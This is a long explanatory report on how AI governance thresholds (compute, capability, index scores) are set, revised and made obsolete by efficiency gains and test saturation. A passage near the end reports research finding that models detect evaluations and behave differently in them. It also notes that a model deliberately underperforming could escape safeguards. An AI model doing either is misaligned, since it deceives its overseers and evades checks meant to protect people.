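# Keeping AI Governance Thresholds Current: Periodic Review, Expert Panels and Supermajority Votes

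## What an AI threshold does and who can change it

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually apply only above a threshold. Legislators choose a property of a model, or of the company that builds it, and set the value above which duties apply. A developer above the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test its model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Other developers have none of these duties, though ordinary law on privacy, copyright or negligence still applies to them.

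Other fields use thresholds in the same way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform has to assess the systemic risks of its service once it averages 45 million monthly users in the Union. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor, describes thresholds as present in nearly every area of policy, and their use for AI as still immature. The main reason to have one for AI is to save effort. Developers release a great many models, nearly all of them far too weak to help anyone cause a disaster, and examining a model properly takes time and skilled people. A threshold lets a regulator leave most models alone. But AI changes quickly, and a number in a statute stays the same until someone with the authority to change it does so.

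### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic. Training a model takes an enormous number of small calculations that adjust the model's internal values. One basic step, such as a single multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses both training compute and hardware speed as possible triggers for regulation. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had one threshold of each kind: 10^26 operations for a training run, and 10^20 operations per second together with very fast networking for a computing cluster.

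Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and about ten years to reach 10^26. Real training runs would take longer because they don't sustain the rated speed.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed such a threshold. In one method from a Forum technical report, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and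 some without, and testers measure how much more often the group with help succeeds.

A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself, meaning the probability of a loss combined with its size. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have decades of flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct of the three and the hardest to put into practice.

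Companies mostly use capability thresholds in the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Governments have mostly used compute.

### Why legislators chose compute

Timing is a large part of the answer. A developer can work out training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models takes the number of parameters (the adjustable internal values), multiplies it by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and multiplies the result by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens that gives

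6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's line and below California's. While the training runs, records of chip use supply a running total. Nobody can run a capability test on a model that does not exist yet.

Heim and Koessler add several other advantages of using compute. It costs little to calculate, and the cloud companies that rent out the chips can check usage without seeing a developer's code or data. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold mostly leaves out universities and small firms. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assume, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. Cheating is also difficult, because with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model. If the threshold were a benchmark score instead, a developer might tune a model to avoid crossing it.

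Compute is easy to measure, but legislators care about danger, and the link between them is loose. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these three correlations is tight, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, then test those models to determine which safeguards they need. The researcher Sara Hooker had been more sceptical, arguing that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Both sides agree that the relation between compute and danger shifts as training methods improve. Even if compute is used only as a first filter, missing dangerous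 models is a serious defect.

Outsiders could verify compute, but at present regulators largely depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking reported figures or detecting undisclosed training runs. The compute totals also cover only training. A model can often do better if it computes for longer while answering a question, a phase called inference, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of the existing regimes, finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

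People also disagree about which computation should count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because in the cases they knew in 2024 later refinement usually added around 1%, and re-measuring every refined version would be a burden. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington instead included later stages such as fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). The counting rule may therefore need revision separately from the number.

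### The numbers in force and proposed

Two thresholds recur, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU uses 10^25 in *Article 51* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, and the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed the same figure for the United States in June. California's SB 53, whose definitions appear on the legal site Counsel Stack, uses 10^26, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. South Korea also uses 10^26, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

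| Instrument | Training compute | Further tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 | none needed; the Commission can also designate models on other grounds | in force |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million for a "large" developer | in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | state-of-the-art technology; possible broad effect on fundamental rights | in force since January 22, 2026 |
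| FRONTIER Act | above 10^26 | revenue and AI spending over 36 months, in two higher tiers | introduced July 23, 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | company proposal |

The column of further tests matters because the duties fall on companies, and compute measures only the model. The second test is usually financial. Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. If those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion, the developer would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier as well, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)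 from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a threshold of $100 million in training cost.

The European and Californian thresholds also have different legal effects. Under the AI Act, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, so the figure is a form of evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (roughly, a danger of Union-wide harm) if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 uses its figure to define a frontier model, so a model at or below 10^26 operations is not one, however capable it is.

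That difference now affects real models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. A regulator can cover such models under the existing European text, but under the Californian text someone has to change the threshold first.

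### Where the number sits

How hard a threshold is to change depends on which legal layer sets it. In South Korea, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, but the figure of 10^26 comes from the Enforcement Decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the government issues this decree under the Act without a new vote in the Assembly. The draft decree left additional criteria to a public notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Below that are the science ministry's guidelines on the safety of advanced AI, which help companies apply the rules. At each lower layer, fewer people have to agree to a change, and there is less that the rules can decide.

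Technical detail also often goes in an annex, especially in treaties. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

An amendment changes the main text through the full procedure, while a technical adjustment changes a number, a list or an annex through a simpler procedure that the main text provides. For an EU law, the full procedure requires agreement between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. For a treaty, it usually requires negotiation followed by ratification in each country. How easily a number can be changed depends on whether the main text provides a simpler procedure for it, not on whether the number is in an annex. For example, the EU's 10^25 threshold is in the main text, in Article 51, but the same article directs the Commission to update it by delegated act, a measure that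 takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

SB 53 and three federal bills all start from a threshold of 10^26 but differ on who can change it. To change SB 53's definition, the California legislature has to pass another bill. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection, would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress would then have to approve by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act delegates the most power, since an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the figure, but not lower it, by regulation after public comment. The bill would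 also displace state rules on the same subject, including SB 53's, so control of the number would move from the California legislature to a federal official. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

The drawback of a low layer is that whoever can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, and with less public argument. Executive Order 14110 needed only the president's consent. A new president revoked it in January 2025, which ended the 10^26 reporting duty.

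### How the deciders vote

Where one official makes the change, nobody has to count votes. Legislatures and treaty bodies do, and four terms cover most of their rules.

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. A supermajority is any higher required share, commonly two thirds or three quarters. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favor, though some bodies disregard abstentions. Under consensus, there is no vote, and the chair declares a proposal adopted if no member formally objects. Unanimity and consensus both give each member a veto, but under consensus an unenthusiastic government can let a proposal pass by staying silent, and a government that wants to block it has to object in front of the others.

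In a treaty body with 30 members, all present and voting yes or no, a simple majority is 16 votes, so the blocking minority, the smallest group that can defeat a proposed change, is 15 members. A two-thirds rule requires 20 votes and lets 11 members block. A three-quarters rule requires 23 votes and lets 8 block. Under unanimity or consensus, a single member can block. Two thirds of those voting is also easier to reach than two thirds of all members, because under the second rule an absent member has the same effect as an opponent.

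### Four choices in the design

Anyone who writes a threshold into a law or treaty must first choose what it measures. Existing texts use compute, capability and company size, and new measures keep appearing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies set voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text at the end of the first stage of its training.

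The drafter also has to decide whether the threshold will be reviewed on fixed dates, after some event, or whenever an official thinks it necessary. A third choice is who advises. The AI Act has a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a particular model, which is a different task from recommending a new threshold for all models. The last choice is who decides and what share of the vote they need. If they fall short, the old threshold normally stays in force, whatever the review found or the advisers recommended.

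## How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers train larger models each year, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are well behind the best. Training methods also improve, so a developer can stay below the threshold and still build a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind. LawAI, a legal research group, raised both problems in its comments on a draft of the California report and thinks they can occur at the same time. It expects laws to drift away from their targets by default.

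Researchers' counts of large models are fairly reliable, but their estimates of how quickly methods improve are much less certain. The rate of improvement has more effect on whether a threshold still works.

### More models cross the line

When EU negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, four known models had used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

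They work from the top down, first projecting all the computation the world will use for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on a detailed outside forecast of 3.4 times a year and the rest on the growth of 6.3 times a year that they found in data on past models. They then assign 40% of the computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and running models for users.

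Kumar and Manning then divide the training total among individual models. They assume that each year's largest training run uses between 5% and 50% of the total, and that the split between large and small models follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next factor of ten down used about 9%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

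| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning checked their method on 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell inside the predicted range, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so a later count is a better test. Epoch AI, the research institute whose database they used, has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which would put the mid-2025 figure very close to 33.

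The count is rough, though. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but that could be above it. It rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, and ten as speculative. Where a developer had published too little information, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

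Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

None of these figures is a count of regulated models. The EU would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, for instance, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model might have legal duties too.

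Whether growth in the number of models above a threshold is a defect depends on what the threshold is for. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP is normally more capable than a 2023 model trained with the same compute, because methods have improved. If legislators worry about an absolute level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, this growth is no reason to raise the threshold, because it means more models are a concern. There may still be other reasons to raise it. Regulators have limited staff, and LawAI points out that people may learn from experience that models of a certain size pose few risks or manageable ones. Some laws also target the most advanced models. The "high impact capabilities" in the AI Act are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as these models improve.

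For that kind of aim, Kumar and Manning consider a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to pick out a similar number, the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against trying to follow one fixed level of capability as methods improve.

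A moving threshold keeps the workload steady, but one very large training run can raise it above the compute used for other developers' best models. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from about the same time, would fall below it, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

### The same capability takes less compute

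Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year.

To measure this, Ho and colleagues needed a capability scale that works over many years. The best models soon score close to 100% on any single benchmark, so the researchers took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one score per model.

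They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k separately from progress in methods, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability C fixed, ln F must therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute F needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

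Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods account for 0.30 of that. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute of frontier models, which adds about 0.25 with k at 0.168. The two parts sum to 0.55, so the estimates are at least consistent.

The sixfold figure is still uncertain. It depends heavily on k, which comes from twelve models by one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a gain of about 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20, which Ho and colleagues regard with suspicion. Their full range is 1 to 50. Their central estimate is 9 if they follow the models with the most efficient methods at each date rather than the most capable ones. Earlier studies found slower progress, although Ho and colleagues consider their result broadly consistent with them.

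What this does to a threshold follows from a short formula:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the compute that some capability takes today, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and T(t) is the compute that the same capability takes after t years. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now:

| Yearly gain g | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
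| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

At g = 6, a model as capable as the 10^26 FLOP models of two years earlier would fall below both the EU's threshold and California's. At g = 3, it would fall below California's but stay just above the EU's. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. Two years later, at g = 6, the same capability would cost about $2 million even if chips became no cheaper, so the threshold would no longer separate a few rich companies from everyone else.

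The formula assumes g stays constant, but there are signs that it doesn't. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Neither finding measures g directly. Suppose g is 6 in the first year and efficiency then improves twice as fast, so the second year brings two years' worth of gains. After two years the capability would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the figure in the table.

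The formula also assumes the same g at every scale. Ho and colleagues say that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but that they lack the data to test this. The formula also treats capability as one number. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, while legislators care about particular dangers, such as help with weapons or computer attacks. The compute needed for those abilities could fall faster or slower than the average. T(t) is the compute that a developer using current methods would need, so a developer using older methods would need more.

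### Frontier models below 10^26

Until December 2026, the public had to infer most of this from estimates. Then Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published company data in a post that mainly responded to OpenAI's proposal on pretraining loss. Kaplan and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish both put most of the year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many of them used far less compute, according to ITHome's account of the post.

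Laws that use 10^26 as a definition therefore already cover too few models. South Korea's decree has the same gap as California's SB 53 because a model must meet the compute test as well as the decree's other tests. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the threshold, which could relieve developers of duties as the number of large models grows, but could not extend the law to the efficient models it misses.

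When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it already listed the compute threshold among the points that needed further work, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25. According to ITHome, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient.

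Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would restore coverage for a while. By the formula, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress at g = 6 and 25 months at g = 3. It would also bring in many more models, since Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 are 24 models above 10^26 and 77 above 10^25. No single number avoids both lost coverage and an excess of covered models for long.

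Kaplan's disclosure also casts some doubt on the counts. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. This would be expected if they infer compute from benchmark scores, because an efficient developer can reach a high score with less compute than the method assumes. Epoch AI had declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because newer methods would make the figure too high. The forecasts of 24 or 30 models above 10^26 around the end of 2026 may therefore also be too high. A regulator without access to developers' records would have the same difficulty determining which developers have crossed the threshold.

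### Why equal compute no longer gives equal capability

Better methods lower the compute that every developer needs. Three other techniques are more awkward for a fixed threshold because they make models with similar training compute differ in capability.

One is reinforcement learning. After pretraining, a model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict text almost equally well, and Epoch AI estimates nearly the same training compute for both, 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, they scored 130 and 140 respectively. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137, with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic ran the tests under differing conditions and the compute figures are estimates, but the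 extra compute didn't put GPT-4.5 ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reinforcement learning also makes total training compute harder to define, because much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which looks more like using a model than training it. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and allow exclusions only under stated criteria. This total would still count a FLOP of pretraining the same as a FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though the two are not equivalent.

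A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model benefits from computation somebody else may have paid for. The law firm Cravath notes that this can produce powerful capabilities for a fraction of the FLOP, so models trained with less compute can pose similar risks. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the sixfold annual gain excludes its effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. That difference reflects not only distillation but also published research, stolen secrets and proven techniques, which help a follower do more with the same compute.

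The last is inference, the computation a model does while answering, which training totals leave out. Reasoning models depend on it because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores, because the scores depend partly on how much computation the models used to answer.

OpenAI's models show how unreliable these techniques can make a compute threshold. The table lists Epoch AI's compute estimates alongside capability numbers from Ho and colleagues. The last three models are small reasoning models at their high-effort settings.

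| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | probably below 10^25 | 2.16 |
| o3-mini | probably below 10^25 | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the three weakest models and probably misses the three strongest. The benchmarks somewhat overstate the abilities of reasoning models, and a small model may know less about a subject such as virology than its mathematics score suggests. Even so, an official who ranked these models by compute alone would get their order of capability nearly backwards.

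### Compute as a first filter

Much of this matters less if compute is used only as a first filter, followed by testing, as Heim and Koessler propose. Kumar and Manning cite this argument with approval. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release, because the alternatives meet a regulator's other needs less well.

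The growing number of models does little to weaken this argument, because the regulator can review and clear any harmless model the filter picks up. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 48 new models will cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028, or about one a week. The top of their range is about two a week. An office could probably register each model and make a first check at that rate, but it could not give each one months of expert testing. Developers of middling models could also fairly complain if the full set of duties applied to them automatically. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could lighten the duties on less risky models while adding staff, or exclude some models altogether.

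If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, nobody tests it, so good tests at the next stage can't correct the mistake. Anthropic's evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 now misses frontier models, and so fails to serve the one purpose Heim and Koessler gave it. A threshold of 10^25 does better, and the EU can also designate a model below its threshold on other grounds, but somebody first has to notice the model without the help of the compute filter.

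Legislators could leave a margin by setting the filter low from the start. At g = 6, it would have to start at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to catch every model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models for the next two years. A lower filter means more models to check. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and the database is more likely to lack smaller models. Each tenfold cut therefore multiplied the number of models by three to five or more, and would keep the filter effective for about 15 months longer.

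## Stating and revising a threshold in terms of capability

A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of how much compute its training used. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous ability tenfold, a model with that ability still crosses the threshold. When McCandlish disclosed how little compute Anthropic's models had needed, he argued that rules should also take account of what a model can do, according to ITHome. However, capability thresholds depend on tests that also go out of date.

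### From a feared harm to a passing mark

A developer that writes a capability threshold usually starts from a harm. In biology, a common scenario is a small group without specialist training releasing a dangerous pathogen. The developer asks what stops such a group today, and if the answer is mostly a lack of know-how, it looks for a model's ability to give expert guidance. One example the Frontier Model Forum gives from company frameworks is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has used almost the same wording in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

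Nobody can test for this directly, because a real test would produce a weapon. Testers use a substitute, such as the Forum's simulated attack by novices. The developer also has to choose which result counts as crossing the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is a threefold increase in the novices' success rate. If 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of 20 succeed with it, the rate rises from 20% to 50%. That is an increase of 2.5 times, so the model appears to be below the threshold. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.7, so the model might be no help at all or might be far past the threshold. Even with 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.8 to 3.4, which still includes the threshold. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance what to do when this happens.

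Many company thresholds also take safeguards into account. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a capability threshold as a level of ability paired with adequate safeguards, and reserve "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Under the first definition, a threshold may need revision when a safeguard fails, even if no test score has changed.

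The scenario can also become outdated before the test does. A scenario about novices asking a chatbot questions, for example, leaves out an agent that orders materials or runs laboratory software by itself.

### Tests that become too easy

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, describes it like this:

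expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a(C − D) rises from −1 to 1, the expected score rises from 27% to 73%. An equal increase from 3 to 5 raises the score only from 95% to 99%, and a few errors in the answer key can hide that gain.

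A 60% threshold on such a benchmark still covers every new model, but the benchmark no longer separates models slightly above the threshold from those far above it. A regulator who wants to raise the threshold first needs a benchmark with harder questions.

METR ran into this problem with its best-known measure, the length of software task a model can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the estimates from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few left that could show its upper limit. The confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a legal threshold of 24 hours would have fallen well inside it. By November, METR was still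 reporting, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### The same model with a larger budget

A test score depends on both the model and how testers used it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. Users also keep finding better prompts and connecting models to new tools after release, so a model that failed a test in March may pass it in September with no change to its parameters.

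The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured one of these influences in 2026 by varying how many tokens an agent could use on each task (*More compute, more capability*). On software engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, where the limit went up to 5 million, the gain was about 22%. On AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took as many as 50 million.

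Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

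The token budget used in testing can change whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the legal threshold were 8 hours of expert work, the same models would cross it only with the larger budget. The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

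More tokens do not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and software attacks are tasks of this kind.

A capability threshold therefore has to state a token budget as well as a passing score. A sensible budget might be the number of tokens a plausible attacker could afford, which would have to rise as tokens get cheaper. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model complete harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. Without such methods, it will be expensive for a regulator to show that a model is below the threshold.

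### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need a model to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this gets harder because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. A test environment that seemed realistic to earlier models may therefore look artificial to newer ones.

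OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of cases in the test and 5% to 24% in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes an evaluation.

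This seems to be because the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them.

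The study measured behavior, while most capability thresholds concern ability. Even so, if a model's guess about a test can move its score this much, a score close to the passing mark is weak evidence. A model that does badly on purpose is more worrying for a threshold, because a low score would exempt it from safeguards.

### A cut-off on a composite index

One way to deal with individual tests going out of date is to combine many of them. With the Epoch Capabilities Index, researchers can add hard benchmarks as old ones saturate, and they don't have to run every test on every model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

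Suppose a law applied to every model with an index score of at least 154, about the score Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best model would be 28 points above the threshold after two years. For comparison, 22 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4o from its much stronger reasoning model, o3, on Anthropic's version of the index. This would not be a problem if 154 marked a real danger, but a law meant only for the leading models would by then cover models two years behind them.

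To follow the leading models, legislators could set the threshold 14 points below the best score, which would cover models up to about a year behind. But developers would struggle to plan around a threshold that moved whenever the best score did. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The law could instead raise the threshold by 14 points every January, but that would rely on a forecast of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. If scores rose faster than the schedule assumed, the threshold would fall further behind the leading models each year.

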